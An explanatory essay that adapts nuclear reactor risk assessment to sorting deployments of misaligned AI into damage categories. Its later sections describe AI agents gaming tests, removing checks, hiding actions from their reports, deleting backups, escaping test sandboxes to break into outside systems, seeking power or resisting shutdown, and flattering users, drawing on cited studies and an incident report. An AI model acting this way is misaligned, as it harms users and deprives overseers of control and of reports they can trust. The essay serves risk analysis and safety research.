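# Sorting deployments of misaligned AI into damage categories by type and severity

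## How nuclear risk assessment sorts reactor accidents

In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways an accident in a complicated system can unfold, estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do to people and property, and add up the results. Nuclear engineers have used PRA since the 1970s because the accidents that worry them most are too rare for them to estimate the frequency by counting past cases. A reactor has thousands of parts that can fail in combination, so there are far too many possible accidents to follow each one all the way to its effects on the public. Analysts therefore group accidents that will behave alike from some point onwards, and treat each group as a single accident after that point.

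Something similar might work for artificial intelligence. A misaligned model tends to act against what its developers or users intend, and people could end up deploying one in many ways and for many reasons. If these deployments fall into a few groups with similar consequences, an analyst could estimate the harm for each group. That is an open question, and it is hard to judge without knowing how analysts sort reactor accidents.

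### From a burst pipe to a harmed public

Analysts divide a nuclear PRA into three levels. The standard definitions appear in the IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024), a draft guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear body of the United Nations system. (The agency writes "safety assessment" where Americans write "risk assessment".)

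Level 1 covers an accident from its initiating event to core damage. An initiating event is whatever first upsets normal operation, such as a burst pipe or a lost connection to the electricity grid. Core damage means that the nuclear fuel has overheated and begun to break down or melt. Level 1 produces a list of the routes from initiating events to core damage, with an estimate of how often, per year of operation, an accident would follow one of them.

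Level 2 covers the stage from core damage to the release of radioactive material. Most reactors sit inside a containment, a thick sealed building meant to hold in whatever escapes from the reactor. Level 2 analysts estimate whether the containment would hold, how much material would get out if it did not, and when.

Level 3 covers the harm caused by the release. Wind carries the material over the surrounding country, and analysts estimate the illness and death that follow, the contamination of land and food, and the cost.

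Each level draws on a different kind of knowledge. Level 1 rests largely on records of how often pumps, valves and people fail. Level 2 rests on the physics of melting fuel. In *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks*, a 1993 methods report, Gorham, Breeding and colleagues noted that computer codes from different groups often contained contradictory models and gave different results for the same starting conditions. They therefore convened panels of outside specialists, who weighed the codes against the experiments and supplied probability distributions for the most important unknowns. Level 3 needs weather data and assumptions about emergency measures. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may not be good at the others, which is one practical reason for dividing the problem into stages with a clear handover between them.

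### Twenty-five ways a blackout can end

Surry Unit 1, a reactor in Virginia, illustrates Level 1. It was one of five plants in NUREG-1150, a study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished in 1990. Gorham and colleagues documented the study's methods. The analysts expected Surry to lose its grid connection about once in thirteen years. Diesel generators on the site normally then take over. If they also fail, the plant has no alternating current from any source, which is called a station blackout. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, and most of the pumps that would remove it have no power. The remaining pump is an auxiliary one that runs on steam and needs only batteries for its controls.

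An event tree is a diagram of what can happen after an initiating event. It splits at each system or human action that could change the outcome, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each complete path through the diagram is an accident sequence.

When the steam-driven pump works, the relief valves close as they should, and the pump seals can be cooled from the neighbouring Unit 2, the operators have seven hours to restore power before the core melts. If a relief valve sticks open, coolant escapes through it and they have only one hour. If the auxiliary feedwater fails outright, the path ends in core melt. The full Surry tree for this initiating event has 25 paths, 14 of which end in core melt.

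A single path covers many possible accidents. "Feedwater fails" includes every combination of broken parts and mistaken actions that could stop the water. Analysts find those combinations with a fault tree, a second kind of diagram, which works back from a system's failure to the faults that could cause it. The Surry fault trees fill more than a hundred pages. Analysts keep only the minimal combinations, those in which removing any one fault would save the core. Gorham and colleagues pointed out that each initiating event is also a group, representing a large set of events that place similar demands on the plant's safety systems.

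The frequency of an accident sequence is the frequency of its initiating event multiplied by the probability of each failure along the path. For Surry, the sequences that start from events inside the plant or from a lost grid connection added up to about 4.1 core damage accidents per 100,000 years of operation. Blackouts made up roughly 69 percent of that. The total is uncertain, since the analysts' 95th percentile was nineteen times their 5th.

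### Why stop at core damage, and why go on

Core damage matters because a reactor's most dangerous material is in its fuel, and very little of it can reach the public while the fuel stays intact. Analysts can therefore use core damage as a surrogate end state, an earlier outcome that is easier to estimate than the deaths and illness it stands in for. It is also the point where the calculation changes, from mostly dealing with equipment whose failures analysts have seen before to modeling the physics of molten fuel and then the weather.

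Most nuclear plants have estimates for damaged fuel and escaped radioactivity but not for the resulting harm to the public. According to the IAEA, analysts have carried out Level 1 and Level 2 studies for almost every nuclear power plant in operation or under construction, but Level 3 studies only for some plants in some countries. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project* (Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues, 2022), a draft of part of the NRC's successor to NUREG-1150, reports that the agency went more than thirty years without sponsoring a new Level 3 study.

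The chosen surrogate does not suit every reactor. In some molten salt designs the fuel is already liquid, and the IAEA notes that core melt has no meaning there. At Peach Bottom, another of the five NUREG-1150 plants, the difficulty was the order of events. Some accidents there left the core cooling systems running but disabled the systems that remove heat from the containment. The containment might then fail before the core was damaged, and its failure could disable core cooling. To find out whether such an accident would damage the core, the Level 1 analysts had to use the Level 2 event tree and include its result in their own total. The levels divide one continuous process for convenience, so a Level 1 result sometimes depends on Level 2 analysis.

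A more serious problem is that counting core damage accidents treats them all as equal, though their severity varies widely. At Three Mile Island in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment kept in nearly all of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no comparable containment, and its 1986 accident spread radioactive material across Europe.

The Surry accidents differ in the same way, if less dramatically. In a slow blackout, the steam-driven pump runs until the batteries die, so the core damage comes late. In a fast blackout, the pump fails at the start. Both end with molten fuel and no power, but the fast one leaves much less time to restore electricity or evacuate people nearby. The accident called Event V is a large break in a pipe that connects the reactor to a lower-pressure system outside the containment. It made up about 4 percent of Surry's core damage frequency,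 sixth among seven groups, but that ranking doesn't reflect the path it gives radioactive material around the containment.

Analysts sort core damage accidents into plant damage states before analyzing what happens next. Gorham and colleagues define a plant damage state as a group of accidents with similar starting conditions for that later analysis. For the Surry plant, they defined the states by seven features of the plant at the onset of core damage, such as whether power was available or recoverable. Many combinations of these features were contradictory, and many others fell below the analysts' cutoff of one in ten million per year, so only 25 states remained. For the next stage, they condensed these into seven groups, including slow blackout and fast blackout.

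Duflot, Rahni and colleagues (2014) write in *A new interfacing approach between level 1 and level 2 PSA* that these states do for Level 2 what initiating events do for Level 1. The Level 2 analyst starts from the state and doesn't need to ask which pump broke first. This is safe only if the accidents in a state are similar enough, so under the IAEA guide, analysts should be able to treat them all the same way. The guide also recommends that the frequencies of all the states add up to the core damage frequency from Level 1, since a mismatch means that someone has dropped a sequence or counted it twice.

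### Two more rounds of sorting

NUREG-1150 followed the accident from each plant damage state through another event tree, made of questions about melting fuel and rising pressure. These included whether the containment sprays work, how much hydrogen burns, whether the reactor vessel breaks, and how large the hole is. The Surry tree had 71 questions, and the trees for three other plants had more than a hundred each. If each of the 71 questions had three possible answers, the number of conceivable paths would have 34 digits, so the paths had to be sorted into groups.

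The analysts grouped the paths into accident progression bins, each containing paths that present similar starting conditions for estimating the release. Surry's bins recorded eleven features of the accident, including whether and when the containment failed and when the sprays, which wash radioactive material out of the air, were running. For Event V, they recorded whether the broken pipe was under water. The analysts did not carry most details of each path, including the answers to most of the 71 questions, into the release estimate.

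The analysts then estimated each bin's source term, which is the amount, makeup and timing of the radioactive release. They then sorted similar releases into source term groups, because the program that calculates effects on the public took too much computing time to run for every release. They ran it once for each group, using many samples of weather, to estimate eight measures of harm, including early deaths and delayed cancer deaths.

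| Group | What its members share | Number per plant in NUREG-1150 |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Demands on the safety systems | Mostly 10 to 15 |
| Plant damage states | Condition of the plant when core damage begins | About 25, usually condensed to about 10 |
| Accident progression bins | Conditions that shape the release | A few hundred to a few thousand |
| Source term groups | Character of the release | About 50 |

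The number of categories changes from one stage of the analysis to the next because the categories are closer to a compromise than to natural kinds of accident. They balance the detail the next calculation needs against the number of times analysts can practically run it. Analysts could keep thousands of bins for the quick release models, but only fifty groups for the slow consequence program.

The staged layout also lets analysts examine the results between stages. A single total, the sum of every frequency multiplied by its consequence, does not show whether the danger comes from frequent small accidents or rare enormous ones. In a review of how its own staff used PRA, the NRC (1994) warned that such a total is simple but can mislead.

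### From the Reactor Safety Study to the current standards

The first nuclear PRA in the United States was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted to tell a sceptical public how likely a major reactor accident was, when no commercial plant had yet had one. It gave the job to Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The commission had a result in mind, and one commissioner opposed publishing the study if it showed even a single death, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which covers the historian Thomas Wellock's book on the subject.

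Rasmussen's team calculated the probabilities of chains of component failures, and Level 1 still uses this approach. Critics strongly attacked the study's low risk estimates, chiefly for understating their uncertainty, and a review group under H. W. Lewis reported on the study to the NRC in 1978. Two accidents supported the study's basic picture of small failures combining into a large one. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the foam around the electrical cables, which disabled safety equipment. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

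Plant damage states took on their present role as analysts learned to link the stages in a single calculation. In 1982 Stanley Kaplan, and then Kaplan with Dennis Bley and John Garrick, published a way to write a whole PRA as a chain of matrices. Each matrix is a table of probabilities, with a row for each group at one stage and a column for each group at the next. Gorham and colleagues used this method for NUREG-1150. The method requires each group to contain similar accidents, because a state that mixes dissimilar ones will have a row of probabilities that fits none of them.

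NUREG-1150 was partly an answer to Rasmussen's critics. It assigned ranges to more than a hundred uncertain quantities for each plant and repeated the entire risk calculation 150 to 250 times with values drawn from those ranges. Apart from the weather, it left out uncertainty in the consequence models. By 1994, according to the NRC, essentially every American reactor operator was performing a PRA, and an advisory committee had already complained that the NRC's own staff used the technique unevenly.

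Complaints like that led to standards. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society maintain a joint standard for PRAs of nuclear plants. The IAEA published its Level 2 guide in 2010 and drafted a replacement in 2024. The American standard and the IAEA guides both leave analysts a good deal of room in how finely to sort accidents. Surry's states were defined by seven features, while Duflot and colleagues listed 36 for a 900-megawatt French reactor. One of the 36 separates a failed cooling pump from a working one that the operators forgot to start. Duflot and colleagues also wrote software to assign accidents to states, which people had been doing largely by hand.

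### The same scheme for AI

In the proposed transfer to AI, the event "a misaligned model was deployed" takes the place of core damage, and types of misaligned deployment take the place of plant damage states. A misaligned deployment is the use of one AI model in one setting over a stated period, where the model tends to act against what its developers or users intend. Everything that led up to it, from flawed training to a test that missed the problem, corresponds to Level 1. The damage that follows corresponds to Levels 2 and 3. The attraction is the same as with reactors, since an analyst might be able to estimate how often developers deploy misaligned models without first tracing every injury and loss that could result. So is the weakness, because a count of misaligned deployments would put a chatbot that flatters its users next to an agent that disables its own monitoring. Hence the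 need for damage categories, groups of misaligned deployments that analysts expect to lead to similar consequences. Four kinds of conduct are candidates:

- Reward hacking: getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task as intended.
- Sycophancy: telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.
- Sabotage: deliberately damaging the work, or the oversight, that a model has responsibility for.
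- Power-seeking: acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence beyond what the task needs, including resisting shutdown.

No published AI risk assessment appears to carry out this scheme in full, so it is a proposal to test. The nuclear precedent offers the least guidance on deliberate harm, where the stakes may be highest. Hunter and colleagues excluded malevolent acts, such as terrorism and sabotage, from the new Level 3 study. The accidents in a reactor PRA come from equipment failures, human error, and hazards such as earthquakes and fires. Sabotage by a model, and some power-seeking, would instead involve a system working against the people trying to keep it safe.

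## What makes a group of accidents a valid category

A group of accidents is a valid category only if it helps in calculating harm, so the standard for a good group depends on how harm is calculated. For example, sorting the Surry nuclear plant's core damage accidents by the day of the week they began would put each accident in exactly one of seven groups. Those groups would be useless because accidents that began on the same day can range from mild to severe.

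### The risk equation

Gorham and colleagues wrote a plant's annual risk as a sum of products:

> R(m) = Σ f(j) × p(j→k) × s(k→l) × c(l, m), summed over every j, k and l

R(m) is the amount of one kind of harm to expect per year, such as early deaths or delayed cancer deaths. The factors are:

- f(j), the frequency of plant damage state j, in accidents per year of operation.
- p(j→k), the probability that an accident in state j goes on to accident progression bin k.
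- s(k→l), which is 1 if bin k belongs to source term group l and 0 if it does not.
- c(l, m), the average harm of kind m from a release in group l, taken over many samples of weather.

Slow blackouts at Surry have a mean frequency of about 2.2 per 100,000 years. Their most likely outcome, with a probability of 0.171, is a bin in which the reactor vessel stays intact, the containment holds and the sprays run throughout. Multiplying the two gives about 3.8 such accidents per million years. The analysts then multiplied this frequency by the average harm of the bin's source term group. They added up the results for every state and bin to get the plant's risk.

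Each factor after the frequency depends only on the group the accident leaves and the group it enters. The factor p(j→k) has no term for the pump or pipe that started the accident, and c(l, m) has none for the blackout. By the time the analysts reached deaths and cancers, they had discarded everything about the accident except the release group it ended in. The definition of each group must therefore include what Gorham and colleagues call "all the important conditions for the next analysis stage".

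### Seven letters for a damaged reactor

Each of the seven features that define Surry's damage states has a short list of possible values.

| Feature when core damage begins | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Reactor coolant system | No break; large, medium, small or very small break; ruptured steam generator tube; ruptured tube plus a leak on the steam side; large break into a connected system (Event V) |
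| Emergency core cooling | Injected water and now recirculating it; injected water only; off but recoverable; off for good; low-pressure pumps available |
| Containment heat removal | Running or ready; off but recoverable; off for good; sprays work but cannot remove heat |
| Alternating current | Available; partly available; off but recoverable; off for good |
| Emergency water tank | Water already in the containment; could go in if power returns; cannot go in; trapped in the upper compartment |
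| Heat removal through the steam generators | Feedwater running, with the generators at high or at low pressure; steam-driven pump failed at the start; steam-driven pump ran until the batteries died, with the generators at high or at low pressure; no feedwater and no prospect of any |
| Cooling for the pump seals | Running; off but recoverable; off for good |

Each value has a letter, so a damage state is a string of seven letters. Fast blackout, for example, is TRRR-RSR. The T means no pipe has broken, the Rs mean cooling, power and the rest are off but could come back, and the S means the steam-driven pump failed at the start. A D in place of the S marks one of the slow blackouts.

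The values in the table allow 46,080 different strings. The analysts kept 25.

The analysts chose these features because the next stage begins with them. The first dozen or so of the 71 questions in the next event tree cover the size of the break, the emergency cooling, the sprays, the power supply, the water tank, the steam generators and the pump seals, and the damage state determines nearly all of the answers. Several of the values describe what could still happen more than what already has. For example, a plant that could get its electricity back is more likely to save its containment than one that could not, even if the two look identical when the fuel begins to fail.

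The list includes almost nothing about causes. *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to the NRC's NUREG-1150, follows one possible accident at the Surry nuclear plant from beginning to end. The grid fails, two diesel generators do not start, and nobody restores either source of power within an hour. A relief valve sticks open on the steam side, which drains the water supply for the feedwater pump, and the operators do not open a valve to a backup tank. This is one of 216 combinations of failures in its accident sequence, and that sequence is one of three in the blackout tree that end in the code TRRR-RSR. After assigning the code, the analysts no longer use the details of the diesel and valve failures.

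Sorting accidents into categories involves some rounding. In the NRC's example, the steam-driven pump ran for about an hour before its tank emptied, yet the accident is labeled S. In a slow blackout, the pump lasts roughly four hours. The analysts evidently judged that one hour was closer to no pumping at all than to four hours.

### Four tests

The risk equation gives the right total only if its categories meet four conditions:

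1. They cover every case, or the sum leaves out some of the risk.
2. They exclude one another, or the sum counts some of the risk twice.
3. Each one screens off the past, so that a single row of probabilities is right for all its members.
4. Analysts can assign a case to its category from the evidence they have.

No real study meets the coverage test perfectly. In one core melt path in Surry's blackout tree, a relief valve sticks open on the reactor side, another sticks open on the steam side, and the feedwater fails. This path has no damage state because its frequency fell below the analysts' cutoff of one in ten million per year. The cutoff has little effect on the risk estimate unless the discarded accidents are extraordinarily harmful. A state right at the cutoff would account for about one in 410 core damage accidents, so it would have to do about 410 times the average harm to double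 the plant's risk.

Accidents that nobody thought of are more worrying. The NRC advised caution about any core damage frequency below one in 100,000 years, because the analysis might have missed some events. Peach Bottom's estimate for internal causes, 4.3 per million years, is below that threshold. Surry's figure of 4.1 per 100,000 years leaves out core damage from earthquakes, which the analysts estimated separately at 12 or 2.5 per 100,000 years, depending on which of two earthquake hazard studies they used. With the higher figure, most of the core damage at Surry would lie outside the list of 25 states.

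Categories can easily overlap unintentionally. To present their results, Gorham and colleagues condensed Surry's bins into seven summary groups. One held accidents that bypass the containment, and another included accidents in which the molten core eventually eats through the concrete floor. Because a single accident can do both, the analysts ordered the groups and assigned each bin to the first group whose criteria it met. Bypass came before melt-through because it matters more to people outside the plant.

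Assigning accidents to damage states is easier in a reactor study than almost anywhere else, because the analysts themselves list the failures in each accident and can read the state off the list. Sometimes the list lacks the detail needed to do this. At Peach Bottom, the analysts had defined some accident sequences so broadly that a single sequence could leave the plant in more than one state. They added event trees, called bridge trees, to cover systems the original trees had skipped, then divided the combinations of failures within each sequence among the states. At the other four plants, each sequence led to only one state.

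Duflot and colleagues automated this kind of splitting. If a large pipe breaks and every emergency electrical board fails, the high-pressure injection pumps have no power and cannot work. If a large pipe breaks and the containment sprays fail, the pumps might or might not work, so the French method splits the case in two. It keeps the original case at its full frequency, now marked as having working pumps, and adds a rarer case in which the pumps also fail. This counts a few accidents twice, because the new case's frequency should be subtracted from the original's, but the error is tiny when pumps seldom fail.

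### Screening off

Screening off is the hardest of the four conditions to check. In symbols, it is

> P(consequence | category, history) = P(consequence | category)

The vertical bar means "given", and "history" stands for everything else that is true of the case up to that point. The equation means that if someone knows the category, learning the history would give them no reason to change their estimate of the harm.

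Grouping accidents that have different chances of breaching the containment can produce wrong estimates when the mix of accidents changes. Suppose that 90 percent of the accidents in a damage state begin with a failed pump, and 1 percent of these breach the containment. The other 10 percent begin with a failed valve, and half of these breach it. The average for the state is 5.9 percent, which gives the right number of breaches as long as the mix stays the same. If the plant's owner then buys better pumps and halves the number of pump accidents, the frequency of the state falls by 45 percent. An analyst who still uses the old average would report 45 percent fewer breaches, but the true reduction is under 8 percent, because most of the breaches came from valve accidents.

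If the expected damage from accidents in a category still depends on what caused them, the category can give a correct total only for the mix of causes that produced its average. This is a serious limitation because one of the main uses of a risk assessment is to decide which causes to remove, and removing a cause changes the mix.

Core damage is a category whose average outcome depends on the mix of accidents in it. In *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), the summary volume of NUREG-1150, the NRC estimated that containment at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant would fail early in a little over half of core damage accidents from internal causes. This is an average over the plant's damage states, weighted by how often each occurs. The NRC also estimated that core damage would be about 52 percent less frequent if one fault, a mechanical failure of the system that shuts down the reactor, never happened.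 The remaining accidents would be a different mix, so the probability of early containment failure would have to be recalculated.

The same condition appears in the theory of Markov chains. A Markov chain is a process that moves from state to state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The chain of matrices that Kaplan and his colleagues devised for PRA has this form. Merging several states of such a chain into one is called lumping. It loses nothing if every member of the merged group has the same total probability of moving to each group at the next stage. If x and y are any two members of category A, then for every next-stage category B,

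> the sum of P(x→z) over all z in B = the sum of P(y→z) over all z in B

In the pump and valve example, the two accidents have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 of breaching the containment, so analysts who merge them lose information. If both probabilities were 0.01, merging them would be harmless even if the accidents differed in every other way.

Two accidents in the same category may reach different bins, as long as the same share of each ends up in each source term group. Analysts who plan to sort coarsely later can therefore start with coarse categories. The choice of categories also depends on which harm they want to estimate. Two accidents that release the same material at different speeds might cause similar numbers of delayed cancers but very different numbers of early deaths, since a fast release leaves less time to evacuate. A category containing both would be good enough for estimating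 delayed cancers but poor for estimating early deaths.

Real accidents never match exactly, so analysts have to decide how much difference to tolerate. They tolerated the difference in the fast blackout with the pump that ran for an hour, but evidently not the difference between two kinds of accident that share the code GLYY-YXY. These are in separate groups among Surry's seven, one for a ruptured steam generator tube and the other for a failure to stop the reactor's chain reaction. The codes match because none of the seven features records whether the reaction has stopped, though the second question in the next event tree is about that. In effect, the analysts separated the groups by an eighth feature that is not in the code.

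The NRC describes analysts assigning accidents to damage states several times, as their information improved and the needs of later stages of the analysis changed. Anyone defining such categories is unlikely to get them right on the first attempt.

### Frequent states and dangerous states

Surry's results give a check on whether the groups that occur most often are also the groups that do the most harm.

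| Group at Surry | Core damage accidents per million years | Share of total | Path around the containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow blackout | 22 | 55% | No |
| Coolant pipe breaks | 6.1 | 15% | No |
| Fast blackout | 5.4 | 13% | No |
| Steam generator tube ruptures | 1.8 | 4% | Yes |
| Other transients | 1.8 | 4% | No |
| Event V | 1.6 | 4% | Yes |
| Chain reaction fails to stop | 1.4 | 3.5% | Only the few with a ruptured tube |

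Steam generator tubes separate the reactor's water from the clean water that becomes steam for the turbine, which is outside the containment. A ruptured tube lets radioactive water into the steam lines. In about 85 percent of Surry's tube rupture accidents, the steam side was also leaking, so radioactive material could escape the plant.

Bypass accidents (Event V and the tube ruptures) make up about 8.5 percent of core damage accidents at Surry, but according to *The NUREG-1150 probabilistic risk assessment for the Surry Nuclear Power Station*, a journal summary of the study, they dominate the risk from internal causes. If "dominate" means more than half, the average bypass accident does at least about eleven times as much harm as the average of the others. The most frequent states therefore don't contribute the most risk.

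In the four most likely bins for slow blackouts, which together account for 40 percent of these accidents, the reactor vessel never breaks and the containment holds. The most likely bin in which the containment fails early is 64th on the list, with a probability of 0.0012. Multiplying that by the frequency of slow blackouts gives about 0.03 such accidents per million years. Event V accidents always bypass the containment, and they happen 1.6 times per million years. The IAEA's draft guide also puts damage states that bypass the containment under a separate heading.

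Event V also had the most uncertain frequency of any group. The analysts' 5th percentile was 0.00004 per million years and their 95th was 5.3, a ratio of more than 100,000 to one. A few very pessimistic values raised the mean to 1.6, while the median was about 0.05, half the cutoff for keeping a damage state. If the analysts had applied the cutoff to medians, they would have dropped Event V, even though it was a major contributor to the plant's risk.

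The estimates of harm are old, and later work has reduced at least some of them. World Nuclear News' *Low risk from major accident consequences* describes a US study, nearly complete at the time of the 2011 Fukushima accident, that found "essentially zero immediate deaths" from the accidents it analysed. The study covered only selected scenarios, so it does not settle how bypass accidents now rank against blackouts, but it does suggest that any ranking by early deaths deserves less trust than it did in 1990.

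The same code can also mean different things at different plants. Peach Bottom's containment is much smaller than Surry's, and the NRC estimates that it usually fails early in the most common kinds of core damage accident there. A blackout at Peach Bottom would therefore need a different row of probabilities from a blackout with the same code at Surry. Analysts avoid the problem by defining damage states separately for each plant, which in effect makes the plant part of the category.

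### How much one word can carry

Calling a deployed model "sycophantic" specifies one attribute. Whether that is enough depends on the attribute, and Surry has examples of both kinds. The code for Event V, a large break leading outside the containment, is the single letter V. The analysts left out the other six attributes, presumably because such a break determines most of what matters, though they still had to ask at the next stage whether the break was under water. The letter T, for no broken pipe, appears in four of the seven groups, including both kinds of blackout, so someone who knows only that an accident is a T knows very little about how it will end.

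"Sycophantic" does not seem to be a valid damage category by itself, because the harm from a model that flatters its users also depends on how it is deployed. The model might be helping people with wedding speeches or advising them on whether to stop taking their medicine, and it might have ten users or ten million. Sycophancy could still be one part of a category that also specifies what people use the model for and how far they rely on it. Treating it as a category by itself would require evidence that sycophantic deployments lead to much the same consequences wherever they occur. Analysts would also need a way to tell that a model is sycophantic, since they won't have a list of its failures.

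## What would be sorted: conduct, motive and deployment

Reactor analysts agree on one unit, core damage accidents per year of operation. Researchers who study misaligned AI models count misbehavior in several units, and a figure in one can't simply replace a figure in another.

### Sessions, tendencies and deployments

A session is one run of a model on one job, such as a conversation or a coding task. Sessions are the easiest unit to count because anyone who reads the record can judge whether the model misbehaved.

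A model's tendency to misbehave is how often it would do so in a given kind of situation, so it depends on the situation as well as the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), for example, concerns models that act on what they believe a task's grader rewards, and treats this behavior as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs. The same model may follow rough rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, yet reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

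A deployment contains many sessions, and its setting determines which situations come up in them. The setting also determines what a misbehaving model can damage, which is why the proposed damage categories sort deployments.

For some kinds of conduct, the setting matters more than the model. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested 11 models as workplace agents in 20 invented scenarios. They used instructions to make one agent misaligned and gave it a goal it could not yet carry out. They then checked whether a later agent with ordinary instructions found the goal in the first agent's saved notes and acted on it. Among the later agents that acted, the share that left the action out of their visible output ranged from 0 to 76 percent across models and from 3 to 92 percent across scenarios.

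### Why a session rate is not a deployment frequency

A deployment's session rate is a weighted average:

> r = Σ w(s) × r(s), summed over every situation s

Here r is the share of sessions in which the model misbehaves, w(s) is the share of sessions that present situation s, and r(s) is the model's tendency to misbehave in that situation. Suppose a model cheats in 20 percent of the sessions where its task is impossible and never cheats otherwise. A test in which half the tasks are impossible would show a cheating rate of 10 percent. In a deployment where one task in 10,000 is impossible, the rate would be 0.002 percent, 5,000 times lower.

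In a test, the researchers choose how much each scenario counts. *Petri* (2025), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a widely used auditing tool. One AI model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the environment of the model being tested, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. Anthropic warns that the scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms", because they average over many scenarios that are not designed to bring out the behavior in question, and considers comparisons between models more informative. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic.

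Even a correct session rate does not show how many deployments are misaligned. Imagine 1,000 deployments of 1,000 sessions each, with misbehavior in 0.1 percent of all sessions. If every deployment has the same rate, each has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one bad session, so about 632 deployments would be affected. But the same 1,000 bad sessions could all come from a single deployment that misbehaves in every session. An analyst who knows only the session rate can't tell whether to fix the model, as the first case calls for, or shut down one deployment, as the second does.

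The calculation for the first case assumes that sessions are independent, which is often false for agents that keep notes. Das and colleagues found that a harmful goal in an agent's memory could survive 100 sessions of unrelated work. They also describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in separate runs had been leaving notes on an improvised message board, and later agents built on them, so treating each run as an independent failure would count one joint event many times.

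### A counterpart to the reactor-year

The natural counterpart to the reactor-year is the deployment-year, meaning one model used in one setting for one year. The unit needs some adjustment because misalignment is a condition, whereas core damage is an event. A model may be misaligned when its deployment begins, or become misaligned later, after an update, a new set of tools or a bad note in its memory. Similarly, a diesel generator can fail to start or fail while running.

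An analyst would therefore need two numbers: q, the probability that a deployment is misaligned from the start, and λ, the yearly rate at which sound deployments become misaligned. If λ is constant, the probability that a deployment lasting T years is misaligned at some point is

> 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−λT)

If q is 1 percent, λ is 2 percent per year and the deployment lasts six months, this comes to about 2 percent. These values are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

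A deployment-year with ten users counts the same as one with ten million, so analysts would have to record the size of each deployment separately. They would also need a rule for when an update or a new tool starts a new deployment, and a threshold for "tends to", since almost any model will misbehave occasionally. They would have to decide whether a developer's own tests count. The Hugging Face incident suggests that these tests should count, at least when the model can reach systems outside the test.

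A harder problem is that deployments of the same model share its flaws. Suppose a new model has a 1 percent chance of being misaligned everywhere, and customers deploy it 10,000 times. The expected number of misaligned deployments is 100, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. Reactors can share a design fault too, but they are separate machines with separate staff. An estimate per deployment-year could give the right average for AI while hiding how widely the results might vary.

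### Sorting by conduct

With the unit settled, analysts need a basis for naming types. One option is conduct, meaning what the model observably does.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, list 16 "failure modes", each with a one-line description of behavior. The list includes all four candidate categories, along with others such as hallucination, excessive refusal and starting risky actions without permission. The researchers wanted to know whether someone could predict, from a set of training data, which failure modes a model trained on it would acquire. To measure each mode, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, and had the model answer each question 20 times. In one sycophancy question, a user asks whether putting all of their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the misaligned answer is enthusiastic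 praise.

The answers a model picks are only a proxy for its conduct, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. When they filtered suspicious examples out of a real training set, the resulting models usually chose fewer misaligned answers, but an audit with Petri showed little benefit in open-ended conversation. Sorting deployments by conduct therefore depends on how the conduct is measured.

Petri's own list was never meant as a classification. Petri's *Scorer*, the documentation for the judge, lists 36 default dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. Some describe misconduct, such as blackmail and leaking. Others record whether the model is fun, whether its software calls are malformed, or whether the auditor performed badly. The current version has 38 dimensions, according to *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from Meridian Labs, one of the two groups that now run the project. *Shallow Beliefs*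 (2026) kept only the 8 of the 38 that bore on misalignment and distinguished between models.

Das and colleagues gave each of their 20 scenarios one of 11 labels, most of which came from earlier research. The table compares how the four candidates fit into the three schemes.

| Candidate | Failure mode in *Alignment Forecasting* | Petri's 36 default dimensions | Workplace scenarios with this label |
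|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits the literal criteria and violates the spirit of the task | None | Removing a test instead of fixing the bug |
| Sycophancy | Puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy | Unprompted sycophancy | None |
| Sabotage | Plants subtle errors that work against the user's goal | None | Reporting an innocent customer for fraud; destroying the only copy of a team's wiki |
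| Power-seeking | Pushes for more access or autonomy than the user asked for | None, though the documentation shows how to add one | Decrypting clients' keys; mining cryptocurrency on idle chips; selling spare computing capacity for its own account |

To check their labels, Das and colleagues gave a panel of Claude Opus judges a file on each scenario and the published definitions, without revealing their own choices. With three votes per scenario, the panel agreed with them on 19 of 20. They disagreed about an agent that deletes a computing cluster's only off-site backup. The researchers chose a label for unauthorized actions that the agent openly reports, while the panel found that no label fitted. The panel may have been right, because in the paper's summary of the scenario, the agent leaves the deletion out of its report.

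Agreement on 19 of 20 scenarios is high, but the researchers had designed and written up those scenarios. An analyst of a real deployment would have only logs, with no account of what the agent was trying to do.

Two of the agreed labels also show that a conduct label can reveal little about what is at stake. In one scenario, an agent taking a coding exam escapes its sealed environment to fetch the answer key. Das and colleagues label this "undermining oversight", although the agent is cheating to get a high score, which is what reward hacking usually means. In another, an agent removes a test that is the only check on a dangerous defect. They label this "reward hacking", although the main result is the loss of a safeguard. An analyst could defend either label in either scenario.

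### How far judges agree

Labels for real sessions are less consistent. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) had three AI judges score the same sessions and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.75 for sycophancy, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.63 for helping with harmful requests. By the usual convention, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.8, and tentative ones require about 0.67.

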